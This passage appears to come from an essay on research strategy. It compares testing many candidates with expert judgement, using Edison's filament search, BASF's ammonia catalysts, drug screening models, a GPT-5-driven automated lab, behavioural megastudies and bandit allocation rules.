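Designing scorers is also easier to teach, since a designer can find out fairly quickly whether a scorer works, while a researcher who picks a poor problem may wait years for comparable feedback. The designer can carefully assess a random sample of candidates and compare the results with the scores. Iyengar did something similar with a small sample of answers already marked right or wrong. He used the checker's error rates on that sample to plan how many attempts and checks to run for new tasks, and came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight.

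Much of the work of picking the best result consists of habits that anyone can learn, such as repeating measurements, reading the winner's code and keeping test answers away from the agents. Hiding the answers raised the score of Meta's AIRA2 agents by 15 points after 24 hours. In earlier experiments described in *AIRA2*, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final entry by its true test score. Stroebl and colleagues suggest making verification a specialized field with its own benchmarks, which would be hard to do for a skill that depended mainly on intuition.

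However, a scorer that works well on one task may do badly on another. A scorer that combined many judges and scoring models picked correct answers to 86 to 93 percent of the math problems in Iyengar's data but only about 43 percent of the science questions, where a single AI judge did better. Sometimes there is also too little data to check how well a scorer works. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) warns that the winner's curse is worst when there is enough data to build a model that looks accurate but not enough to test the decisions it recommends. Its example is a system for matching refugees, with about 30,000 past cases.

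To check a scorer, someone also has to know what the careful assessment should measure. In Anthropic's August study, methods selected on one prompt-injection benchmark barely helped on two others. Measuring them more precisely on the first benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to suspect that the benchmark covered too narrow a range of attacks and decide which other attacks mattered. That decision takes much the same judgement as choosing a good research question.

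## Trial and error in invention and drug discovery

Inventors and industrial laboratories ran large searches by trial and error long before AI agents existed. Thousands of tests helped produce a long-lasting light bulb and a cheap way to make fertilizer. Drug companies later made each test far cheaper but got fewer new drugs per dollar spent.

### Edison's search for a filament

*New Light on Edison's Light*, an Invention & Technology history based on Thomas Edison's laboratory notebooks, reports that theory had already narrowed his search for a light bulb filament, the thin strand that glows. In the popular story, by contrast, he invented the bulb by trying thousands of filament materials.

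Edison wanted customers to switch each lamp on and off separately, as they did with gas, so he had to connect every lamp independently to the main wires. Other inventors' lamps had low resistance and drew large currents, which needed thick, expensive copper wires. A lamp with four times the resistance needs half the current for the same power, so the wires can have a quarter of the cross-sectional area without losing more energy as heat. Edison therefore decided his lamp needed high resistance. According to the Thomas Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System*, he had linked high resistance to this kind of circuit by November 1877, and his laboratory clearly understood the savings in copper a year later.

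This reasoning ruled out many designs but didn't settle which material to use. Edison spent about a year on platinum, which kept melting or breaking. Carbon could stand the heat, but it had burned up in earlier inventors' lamps because they couldn't remove enough of the air. Edison had built better vacuum pumps for his platinum lamps, and these made carbon practical. In October 1879, within weeks of his switch to carbon, his assistant Charles Batchelor got a good light from a few inches of carbonized cotton thread with a resistance of 100 ohms.

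Edison's famous search through plant materials seems to have come mostly after this success. A laboratory record published by the Thomas Edison Papers dates the first bamboo lamps to July 1880. It lists lamp 1,259 as paper and lamp 1,260 as bamboo from a fan, so each number refers to a lamp rather than a different material.

Nobody knows how many materials Edison tried. Nautilus' *Did Edison Accidentally Create a Vital Superconductor* reports that he later claimed to have tested at least 6,000 plants. A biography quoted in Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023) says he rejected more than 6,000 specimens, which could include many samples of the same plant. But Uncommon Content's *Electric lights in England* (2015) quotes the Edison Papers as saying that no one, including Edison, ever counted the experimental lamps. Brandywine Books repeats this and cites an 1890 interview in which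 Edison said he had tried 3,000 theories.

One of Edison's early carbon lamps burned for about 13 hours, and a later bamboo one for more than 1,200. Trying many fibers made the lamp last much longer, but he already had a working design and knew what resistance he needed.

### Mittasch's catalysts

The German chemical company BASF ran a larger search for a catalyst to make ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertilizer. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. The reaction is

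N<sub>2</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> ⇌ 2NH<sub>3</sub>

The double arrow means that ammonia also breaks down, until the two reactions balance. Making ammonia turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure shifts the balance toward ammonia. It also releases heat, so high temperature shifts the balance back toward nitrogen and hydrogen, but at low temperature the reaction is too slow to be useful. A catalyst changes only the speed, so testing more catalysts could not have made up for the wrong pressure and temperature.

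The chemist Fritz Haber measured this balance and showed that a workable combination existed. Carl Bosch, who led the project at BASF, recalled in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932) that Haber also found two good catalysts, osmium and uranium. Neither suited a factory, because the world had only a few kilograms of osmium, and traces of oxygen or water ruined uranium. Bosch needed a cheap, durable catalyst that worked under similar conditions.

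His colleague Alwin Mittasch directed the search. BASF kept 24 small test reactors running day and night for years, and Bosch put the total at 20,000 tests. Johnson (2022) writes in *Making Ammonia* that more than 20,000 materials and mixtures were tested, at 50 to 100 a week. At that rate, 20,000 would take four to eight years. Bosch's count of tests is probably safer than Johnson's count of materials, since some tests must have repeated a material to see how long it lasted.

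Mittasch had reasons for his choice of materials. Beer explains in *Mittasch, Alwin* that Mittasch suspected the metal briefly combined with nitrogen during the reaction. He remembered from earlier work at BASF that metals do this best in the presence of certain stable oxides. The search led to iron mixed with aluminum and potassium oxides.

The main idea also came early. Bosch quotes a patent from April 1910 that describes how such additions keep the metal active. Haber had demonstrated his apparatus nine months earlier, so even at 100 materials a week, BASF could have tested only about 4,000 by then. BASF probably ran most of the 20,000 tests to refine the idea or look for alternatives.

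In the same project, BASF had a problem that testing many materials did not solve. Its first production reactors burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the steel under a microscope and found that hydrogen had seeped into it and removed the carbon that made it strong. His team then tested every suitable metal as a protective lining, but hydrogen either destroyed the lining or passed through it.

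Bosch solved the problem by letting the hydrogen escape. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer jacket and drilled holes in the jacket, so the little hydrogen that passed through the lining could leave before it damaged the jacket. The search for a hydrogen-proof lining had failed because it was based on the assumption that one wall must both hold the pressure and seal in the gas.

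### Cheaper screening and fewer drugs

Drug companies later industrialized this kind of search. In high-throughput screening, robots test a large collection of compounds, often by measuring how each affects a protein that researchers believe matters in a disease. Combinatorial chemistry supplies compounds by joining building blocks in many combinations. With 100 choices at each of three positions, a chemist can design a million molecules.

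Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) reports that combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s, and that the cost of screening a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, rising almost a hundredfold in total.

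Part of the explanation is that most of the money goes to drug candidates that fail, and each stage of testing costs more per candidate than the one before. Cheaper screening saves a lot of money only if the candidates it selects fail less often later. But candidates became more likely to fail in human trials than they were in the 1970s.

### How a little validity offsets a lot of screening

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how this could happen. Each candidate has a score Y from a laboratory test and a true value R, such as how well it would do in patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity, the same quantity as scorer validity (ρ). A company takes a candidate forward if Y is at least some threshold y, and the candidate succeeds if R is at least r. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is

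P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening more compounds lets the company set a higher threshold. If it screens 1,000 for each one it takes forward, it can require a score at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. The table shows this formula's results when 1 percent of all candidates would succeed.

| Compounds screened for each one taken forward | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
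| 1,000 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 21% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 28% | 46% |

When a test's validity is 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14 to 21 percent, while raising the validity to 0.5 increases it to 23 percent. The difference is larger with a poor test. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the success rate, while screening a hundred times as many compounds raises it only from 2.3 to 3.0 percent. Scannell and Bosley point out that many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 in validity small or impossible to measure.

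Screening more compounds helps when the test is good, and it helps most when the test's validity is high and successes are very rare. Cheap screening and valid tests therefore work well together, but Scannell and Bosley advise getting a valid test first.

Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, a tenth of the candidates would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a validity of 0.9, it takes 14 candidates to find each success. With three tests that have a validity of 0.6 and are equally correlated with one another, it takes 70, and a larger share of the candidates that pass still fail. A second test can make the choice worse if it mostly agrees with the first but is only weakly related to the true value.

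Scannell and Bosley suggest that the long decline happened because the average validity of the tests in use has fallen. A disease model that predicts patients' responses well soon leads to good treatments, and companies then have less reason to keep using it, so research moves to diseases whose models predict poorly. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies became too enthusiastic about tests on single molecules, partly because managers can easily count the compounds screened but can only guess at a test's validity.

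The model shows that such a fall in validity could outweigh an enormous gain in screening, but not that this happened. Nobody has measured average validity over those decades, and Scannell and Bosley admit that it is hard to estimate even for well-studied diseases. Rising standards could produce a similar decline, since new drugs have to compete with effective older ones, and in the model the same test performs worse when the standard for success is higher. Without cheaper screening, output might have fallen even further.

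Drug approvals rose from around 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise to better disease models for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases. This explanation fits their argument, but they did not test it.

### An automated laboratory with an AI model in charge of the recipes

AI models can now direct laboratory searches. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method uses the contents of broken-open bacteria to make a protein in a test tube. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, designed the mixtures, and robots ran them.

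The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The cost of a standard fluorescent protein fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, a 40 percent reduction. The best mixture also made 27 percent more protein per liter.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for up to 78 mixtures on each plate, interpreted the results and planned the next round. It also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, several of which appear in the best mixtures. Its proposals included key ingredients of the previous record, which it suggested before anyone had shown it that work.

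People chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success. They also wrote the robots' instructions, set the controls and the number of repeats, and limited the model to ingredients and volumes the machines could handle. When repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40 percent, GPT-5 noted this. Staff then reformulated some stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17 percent.

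Much of the saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, in amounts that people had set. The old record cost $1,676 per liter of mixture, and the new one works out at about $1,280. Roughly five-sixths of that difference comes from using less of these two ingredients, which made up over 90 percent of the original cost. The standard workflow fixed the extract at 25 percent of the volume instead of 30, and the DNA at 58 percent of the earlier amount. GPT-5 found mixtures that made more protein from these smaller amounts. Without the higher yield, the cost per gram would have fallen by only about 23 percent.

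It's also unclear how much the number of mixtures mattered. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after about 12,700 mixtures, but by then GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and Ginkgo had improved the extract and the DNA. OpenAI reports that the model needed three rounds to set the new record once it had the tools and papers. Smith and colleagues didn't run a smaller search with the same improvements, so nobody can separate the effect of the search's size from that of better information and materials.

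One result counts against judging ideas in advance. In the first three rounds, another AI model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. The scoring had no obvious benefit when testing was easy, though this was not a controlled comparison.

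The measurements were good, though not perfect. Most tests used small plates, while the record comes from larger tubes, which let in more oxygen. Among the six finalists, the mixture that made the most protein in plates came fifth in tubes, so the team had to retest a varied group of promising mixtures in tubes to find the cheapest one. When the team used one finalist to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible with a standard laboratory method.

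Automation does not make attempts free either. Smith and colleagues note that chemicals and disposable supplies, rather than staff, are the main cost of experiments in an automated laboratory.

### Discoveries that theory had not predicted

Edison, Mittasch and the Ginkgo team could all measure something close to what they wanted. Edison could see whether a lamp kept glowing or burned out, and Mittasch's test reactors produced ammonia at the pressure and heat of a real plant. A drug screen, by contrast, may measure only whether a compound affects one protein, and a compound that does may not help a patient.

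All of these searches, including the drug screens, also started from a narrowed set of options. Choosing a target protein rules out almost everything else a drug might do, but this helps only if the theory of the disease is right. Edison ran the same risk in his year with platinum. He was right about the resistance he needed but wrong about the material, and testing more platinum spirals would not have corrected the mistake.

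Trial and error was most valuable where theory could not guide the search. Haber knew about iron and had largely given up on it. In a 1910 letter quoted by Johnson, he wrote that after hundreds of trials with pure iron, it finally worked in an impure state. He and Mittasch had both considered pure substances very important. Mittasch's idea about oxides pointed toward the right kind of impurity, but Johnson concludes that the only way to find a suitable catalyst was to make and test each candidate. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes researchers still working out how the industrial catalyst functions, more than a century after BASF began using it.

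Some of these discoveries depended on noticing a promising failure. In the National Park Service's *Beehives of Invention*, a participant recounts that Edison marked such materials "T.A.", for "Try Again". Ordinary cotton thread failed its first test, and a search that kept only the top scores would have discarded it, but Edison saw something in the result that made him return to it later with a better thread.

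Unexpected discoveries don't always need many candidates. During the most productive decades of drug discovery, researchers tested relatively few compounds, often with little idea of how they worked, but observed the effects directly in patients. Scannell and Bosley add that practicing doctors still appear to be a major source of new uses for drugs, although they have only about 1,000 approved drug molecules to observe.

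## Megastudies that test many interventions at once

A megastudy is a field experiment that simultaneously tests many ways of changing people's behavior, using the same population and the same measure of success. In several megastudies, researchers also asked people to predict the results without seeing them. These studies therefore allow a more direct comparison between testing everything and trusting expert judgement than the history of light bulbs and drugs does.

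Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, explain that behavioral scientists usually test ideas one at a time, on different people and with different measures, so nobody can tell which idea works best. In a megastudy, an organizer collects interventions from many teams and finds a partner, such as a pharmacy chain, that can reach its customers and record what they do. The organizer then assigns people to the interventions at random, so any difference between the groups, apart from sampling error, must come from the interventions.

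### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

In the best-known megastudy, published in 2021, Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and their colleagues tried to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed 53 four-week programs in small teams. Keppler's *One motivational strategy could change your relationship with exercise for good* describes their shared template of a workout calendar, text reminders, and points usually worth 22 cents a visit. Each team added its own idea, such as a free audiobook that members could play only at the gym. A control group received a small payment and no program.

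Twenty-four of the 53 programs (45 percent) had a statistically significant effect. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week and that these 24 programs added 0.14 to 0.40 weekly visits. The most effective program included a 9-cent bonus for returning after a missed workout. Only four programs (8 percent) still had a measurable effect in the four weeks after they ended. One of the scientists suggests in Kish's *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise* (2021) that 28 days may have been too short to form a habit.

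Comparing the programs with a group that got no program overstates how well the teams' own ideas worked. Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, points out that few programs did discernibly better than the basic package of planning, reminders and small payments. The best program increased visits by 27 percent over the control group but only 16 percent over the basic package.

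### What picking the winner gained

The winner's curse makes even that lead look too large. The published figures allow a rough correction. An effect had to reach about 0.14 visits to be significant, so each estimate had a standard error of about 0.07. The 53 estimates ran from −0.03 to 0.40. If they follow a normal distribution, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.095. Squaring the two figures gives an error variance of 0.0049 out of a total of 0.0090, so about 46 percent of the variation came from real differences between programs. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, puts the average effect at one extra visit every six weeks, or 0.17 a week. The corrected estimate for the winner is then

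0.17 + 0.46 × (0.40 − 0.17) = 0.28 visits a week

By this estimate, choosing the winning program instead of an average one added about 0.1 visits a week, or one visit every nine or ten weeks.

Some of the rankings also look like luck. A 9-cent bonus for returning after a missed workout came first, while a 16-cent version came fourth. Telling members that most people exercise, and that more do so than before, added 0.345 visits, but the message came last when it left out the increase. Collins reports that only 13 of the 53 programs could be distinguished statistically from any other.

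Larger groups reduce the noise in the estimates, but they can't make the interventions' effects more different. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight sets of text messages about COVID-19 boosters on 3.66 million customers of the pharmacy chain CVS. In the control group, 5.09 percent got a booster within 30 days. The messages added between 0.95 and 1.20 percentage points. Most sets went to more than 300,000 people each, so correcting for the winner's curse lowered the top estimate only from 1.20 to 1.18. The least effective set still had about 80 percent of the benefit of the most effective one.

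Choosing the winning message instead of an average one would produce about one more vaccination for every 800 people. That gain is worthwhile when a text message costs almost nothing, but a pharmacy that picked one of the eight messages at random would have lost little.

Features shared by several interventions can be more informative than which intervention did best. In a megastudy with Walmart's pharmacies, the best of 22 messages told patients that a flu vaccine was "waiting for you". Messages with similar wording also tended to do well, and Duckworth and Milkman cite two other studies that support this finding. The CVS team then used the phrase in all eight of its messages. All eight worked, but there was no message without the phrase to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the phrase helped.

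*National Megastudy Shows that Email Nudges to Elementary School Teachers Boost Student Math Achievement* describes a test of 15 kinds of weekly email on 140,461 teachers with almost three million students. The control group received simple reminders, which is a harder comparison than no emails. According to the version published in PNAS in 2025, emails that mentioned data about a teacher's own students increased the students' progress in math by 2.26 percent compared with emails that didn't. The effect lasted eight weeks after the emails stopped.

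As for the gym winner, Collins notes that its own researchers called for others to replicate such outliers.

### Whether experts could have predicted the results

Three of these studies compared forecasts with results.

| Study | Interventions | Better than the control group | Correlation between forecasts and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 53 | 24 | Nothing robust |
| Flu vaccination (Walmart) | 22 | 22 | Scientists: none; laypeople: 0.6 |
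| COVID-19 boosters (CVS) | 8 | 8 | Experts: 0.24; laypeople: −0.01 |

The gym forecasters included laypeople, public health professors and practitioners from behavioral science companies. Shaywitz quotes the finding that their predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic". They expected good results from a program that asked members to list what kept them from exercising, but it was one of the worst. They also doubted the audiobook program, one of the four with a lasting effect.

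This was a weak test of the forecasters' ability to rank the programs. Collins points out that each forecaster judged only three, so hardly anyone compared similar programs side by side. Each program received about five forecasts from practitioners and nine from professors. The measured effects were also noisy. If 46 percent of their variation was real, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would have had a correlation of only about 0.68 with the measured ones.

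The Walmart forecasters saw all 22 messages. Laypeople ranked them fairly well, but the scientists who had designed them did not, and neither group picked the most effective one. Collins and Bowen disagree about the size of the scientists' forecasts. Collins says the scientists underestimated the average effect by about 25 percent, whereas Bowen says they predicted an increase of 4.5 points when the real one was 2.1. A few very high forecasts might explain the difference, since Bowen's estimate of the average error has a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.3 to 5.9 points.

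In the CVS study, the experts did better than laypeople, though not well. With only eight interventions, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The clearest mistake was about a free ride to the pharmacy and back. Both groups expected it to do best, and the experts' median forecast was an increase of 6.6 points. It added 0.97 points, no more than the same reminder without a ride. The White House had backed a similar offer in 2021 without evaluating it. Testing was useful here much more for showing that an expensive idea didn't help than for finding a slightly better text message.

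Bowen makes a stronger case against the experts. In all three sets of nudge experiments he examined, including the gym and Walmart studies, behavioral scientists' forecasts had larger squared errors than a rule that always predicts no effect. The rule scored better even though all 22 Walmart messages worked, because squared error heavily penalizes optimism. A laboratory choosing between ideas needs to know which is best, and someone who is far too optimistic about everything may still rank ideas well. The rule can't rank them because it gives every idea the same forecast.

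### Who chose the candidates

Even if experts can't predict which interventions will work best, these studies show only that testing can replace their judgement in choosing among candidates. Experts still proposed the candidates. For the Walmart study, the organizers asked about 100 behavioral scientists for designs and received more than 30. They chose nine, which contained the 22 messages, after merging similar ideas and considering feasibility and likely impact.

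The Strengthening Democracy Challenge involved much more screening. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, describes an open call that drew 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. The organizers chose 25 with help from a panel of 29 experts, then tested them in an online survey of 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of the 25 reduced hostility toward supporters of the other party, more than experts had forecast. The average reduction was 5 points on a 100-point scale.

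That success rate is far above the 10 to 30 percent typical of online A/B tests. The experts may have chosen well, or the outcome may have been easy to shift in a survey taken right after the treatment. Testing a random sample of the 227 rejected ideas would have separated these explanations, but nobody tested any of them.

Screening also makes experts look worse at forecasting than they are. Suppose experts' ratings correlate 0.5 with the true quality of all the ideas submitted, and the organizers keep the top tenth by rating. The chosen ideas will average almost 0.9 standard deviations better than the full set. But among the chosen ideas, the correlation between ratings and quality falls to about 0.23, because all of them have high ratings. Experts could therefore be quite useful for deciding what to test even if they are nearly useless for predicting which of the tested ideas will win.

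A fair test of whether people or programs without research taste can propose good interventions would need to include their proposals. Collins suggests a version in which behavioral scientists propose half the interventions and marketers propose the other half, and he doubts that the scientists would win. Newer megastudies still start from existing knowledge. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, for example, recommends popular interventions and those with strong evidence as starting points.

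The organizers also had to choose the outcome, and their choice affected which ideas looked good. Only six of the 25 democracy treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for political violence. A video of British people with opposing politics getting along reduced partisan hostility the most. Correcting people's false beliefs about how many of their opponents support undemocratic actions was the most effective way to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

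### Costs and suitable questions

Testing one more gym program was fairly cheap once the study was running. *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives* reports that participants in the gym chain's program earned $2.04 on average, so rewards for a group of about 1,100 cost around $2,300. That figure excludes staff, software and the agreement with the gym chain, and Duckworth and Milkman warn that a megastudy's fixed costs are considerable.

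An AI experiment can cost much less. Anthropic's whole April run cost about as much as the rewards for eight gym programs, and Gideoni and colleagues' searches on mathematical problems cost $20 each. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the problems and scorers, and the gym figure excludes fixed costs.

The difference in time may matter more. The Walmart organizers asked for designs in March 2020, sent the messages that fall and measured vaccinations until December, so one round took about nine months. The teams had to settle their ideas before seeing any results. Anthropic's agents in August could test an idea with about half an hour of training. A poor first idea does less harm when the searcher can revise it the same day, so the quality of the first ideas probably matters more in a megastudy than in a search by AI agents.

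Detecting small effects also requires very large groups, which few researchers can recruit. In *Can reminder emails compel Americans to save?*, a bank assigned about 250,000 customers to each of eight groups, seven that received different kinds of email and one control.

Megastudies suit questions where many candidates can take the same form and be compared on one agreed measure within weeks. Comparisons of prompts or training methods for a small model are a good fit. Duckworth and Milkman acknowledge that researchers can more easily assign people to different messages than to different laws, and that a fixed format excludes some creative ideas. A laboratory choosing between a new kind of model architecture and a new theory of learning would have trouble putting both into the same format.

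Collins also argues that if megastudies are needed because results from different settings are hard to compare, then the program that works best in one gym may not work best elsewhere. He would trust the gym results in similar gyms but not much beyond them. Testing more programs on the same members would make the ranking for those members more complete without showing whether it holds for anyone else.

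## Dividing effort among research directions

Researchers running a megastudy fix the size of every group in advance, so an ineffective program gets about as many participants as a good one. A laboratory that sees results as they arrive can shift experiments toward the directions that are doing well, but a few lucky results may lead it to shift too early. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. The searcher has to divide trials among options and can learn how well each one works only by trying it.

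### Two directions and 100 experiments

Suppose a laboratory can divide 100 experiments between two directions. Each experiment in direction A has a 30 percent chance of producing an improvement, and each in direction B has a 50 percent chance, but nobody knows this beforehand. Running all 100 in B would produce 50 improvements on average. A plan's regret is the difference between 50 and the average number of improvements it produces. An even split produces 40 on average, so its regret is 10.

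A better plan is to test each direction ten times and then give the other 80 experiments to whichever produced more improvements, tossing a coin if they tie. The ten tests of A yield two fewer improvements on average than ten more tests of B would. The laboratory picks B 82 percent of the time, and when it picks A it loses another 16 improvements on average, so the total regret is about 4.9. With only five tests of each direction, regret rises to 5.7 because the laboratory picks A more often. With 20 tests of each, it is a little over 5 because the laboratory runs ten more tests of A.

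A researcher who has no test results but whose hunches about such choices are right three times in four would have a regret of 5. On this problem, that level of taste does about as well as a sensible testing plan.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A laboratory that tests and then commits can't correct a wrong choice. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a rule that never commits completely. Before each trial, it gives every option the index

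average result so far + √(2 ln n / n<sub>j</sub>)

and tries the option with the highest one. Here n is the number of trials so far, n<sub>j</sub> is the number given to that option, and results lie between 0 and 1. The second term is large for options with few trials.

Suppose A has produced 1 improvement in 5 experiments and B has produced 8 in 15. A's index is 0.20 + 1.09 = 1.29, and B's is 0.53 + 0.63 = 1.17. Under the rule, the searcher tries A next, although A has succeeded less often, because five experiments are weak evidence against it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls this principle "optimism in face of uncertainty", meaning that the searcher acts as if the most favorable possibility consistent with the data were true.

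Auer and colleagues proved that the rule gives an inferior option at most about 8 ln n / Δ<sup>2</sup> trials on average, where Δ is its gap from the best option. In 100,000 trials, this limit is about 1,000 if the success rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and about 9,200 if they are 0.55 and 0.45. Regret rises only threefold between the two cases, because less is lost on each wrong trial when the options are close.

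This guarantee is of little use to a laboratory that can run only 100 experiments. With the example's success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the limit is 921 trials of the worse direction, more than the laboratory can run in total. The rule may still work well, but the guarantee is useful only for much longer searches, and judgement matters more in short ones.

AI research systems use similar rules. Choi and colleagues list *DeepScientist*, the system that tested about 1,100 ideas, among those that choose ideas with an upper confidence bound. Its formula used a language model's ratings of untried ideas, so its choices depended on the model's judgement. Someone also has to give a bandit rule its list of options and its definition of a good result.

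### How many trials it takes to find the best option

A company running A/B tests cares about every customer who sees a bad page, while a research laboratory often cares only about the method it has at the end. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) cites a proof that rules designed to minimize regret, the loss from trying worse options along the way, do poorly at identifying the best option. These rules give the apparent losers so few trials that evidence about them builds up slowly.

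The number of trials needed to identify the best option grows roughly in proportion to the sum of 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> over the other options, where Δ is the difference between an option's average score and the best option's. The difference is squared because averaging four times as many measurements only halves the noise. Suppose a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. To pick the better of two methods 95 percent of the time, a laboratory needs about six runs of each if their averages differ by 10 points, and about 540 of each if they differ by 1 point.

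With five directions, the sum depends mostly on the closest rivals. The gaps in this table are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gaps between the best direction and the other four | Sum of 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|
| All four are 1 | 4 |
| One is 0.1 and three are 1 | 103 |
| All four are 0.1 | 400 |

A single close rival makes the problem about 25 times as hard. But that rival is only a tenth of a standard deviation worse than the best direction, so a sensible laboratory would often stop early and accept either. The laboratory has to judge which differences are worth resolving for its goal, because this can't be calculated from the formula.

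The problem is harder when the number of trials T is fixed in advance and the gaps are unknown. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that for any strategy for K options, there is some problem on which it picks the wrong one with a probability of at least about e<sup>−T/(H ln K)</sup>, where H is the sum of 1/Δ<sup>2</sup>. With 1,000 options, ln K is about 7, so not knowing the gaps can multiply the trials needed by roughly 7. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that with three or more options, there is no single measure of difficulty that one strategy can match on every problem. The best strategy depends on what the searcher can assume, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, though less drastically.

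### Successive halving

Successive halving is a simple rule that splits a fixed budget equally among several rounds. In each round, each surviving candidate gets an equal share of that round's budget, and the worse half then drops out. With 16 ideas and 64 hours of machine time, there are four rounds of 16 hours.

| Round | Ideas still in | Hours for each idea | Total hours each has had |
|---|---|---|---|
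| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The finalists get almost four times the 4 hours that an equal split would give every idea. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) used the rule to choose settings for machine-learning programs by comparing partly trained models and dropping the worse ones. The rule typically reached similar accuracy to standard methods in about a tenth of the time.

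The rule makes crude taste easy to replace. A researcher who could always discard the worse half of the 16 ideas by judgement alone would save roughly the first round, or 16 of the 64 hours. With 1,024 ideas there are ten rounds, so the same skill would save only about a tenth of the budget. The rule works only if an early score predicts the final one. Jamieson and Talwalkar stress that the searcher usually doesn't know how quickly scores settle, so the rule can discard a good idea that starts slowly.

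### More directions than trials

A laboratory with thousands of possible directions can't try each one even once, so it must first decide how many to sample. A larger sample is more likely to include a good direction, but if the sample is too large, the laboratory can't measure any direction well enough to tell whether it is good.

Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, treat each new direction as a random draw from a pool. They assume that the chance of drawing one within ε of the best possible value is roughly ε<sup>β</sup>, so excellent directions are rare when β is large. With n noisy trials, the searcher should sample about n<sup>β/2</sup> directions if β is below 2, or about n / ln n if it is above 2, and use the remaining trials to tell them apart. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 trials, leaving out constants and some slowly growing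 factors.

| β | Chance that a new direction is within 0.1 of the best | Directions to sample | Final shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 1,000 | 0.1 |

When good directions are common, sampling a thousand of them is a mistake even with 10,000 trials available. When they are rare, the search has to sample many directions and still ends up further from the best. With β at 4, reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 would take about 100 million trials. If a better proposer lowered β from 4 to 1, 10,000 trials would be enough to reach 0.01.

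That comparison is extreme, but it shows where a good prior saves the most effort. Carpentier and Valko proved that the searcher can estimate β accurately enough from the trials themselves, so deciding how many directions to sample doesn't require taste. But no allocation rule improves the pool of directions. The model also assumes that directions have nothing in common, whereas in real research you can often learn something about similar ideas from a failure.

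If one test shows whether a direction is good, the earlier rule of 3/p attempts applies. Choi and colleagues also derive this rule for research directions.

### Parallel prototypes

Economists studied the same choice in weapons development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation memorandum, recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system.

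Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether a design is good or poor. Forty percent of designs are good and need another $50 million and 20 months. The rest need $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
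|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

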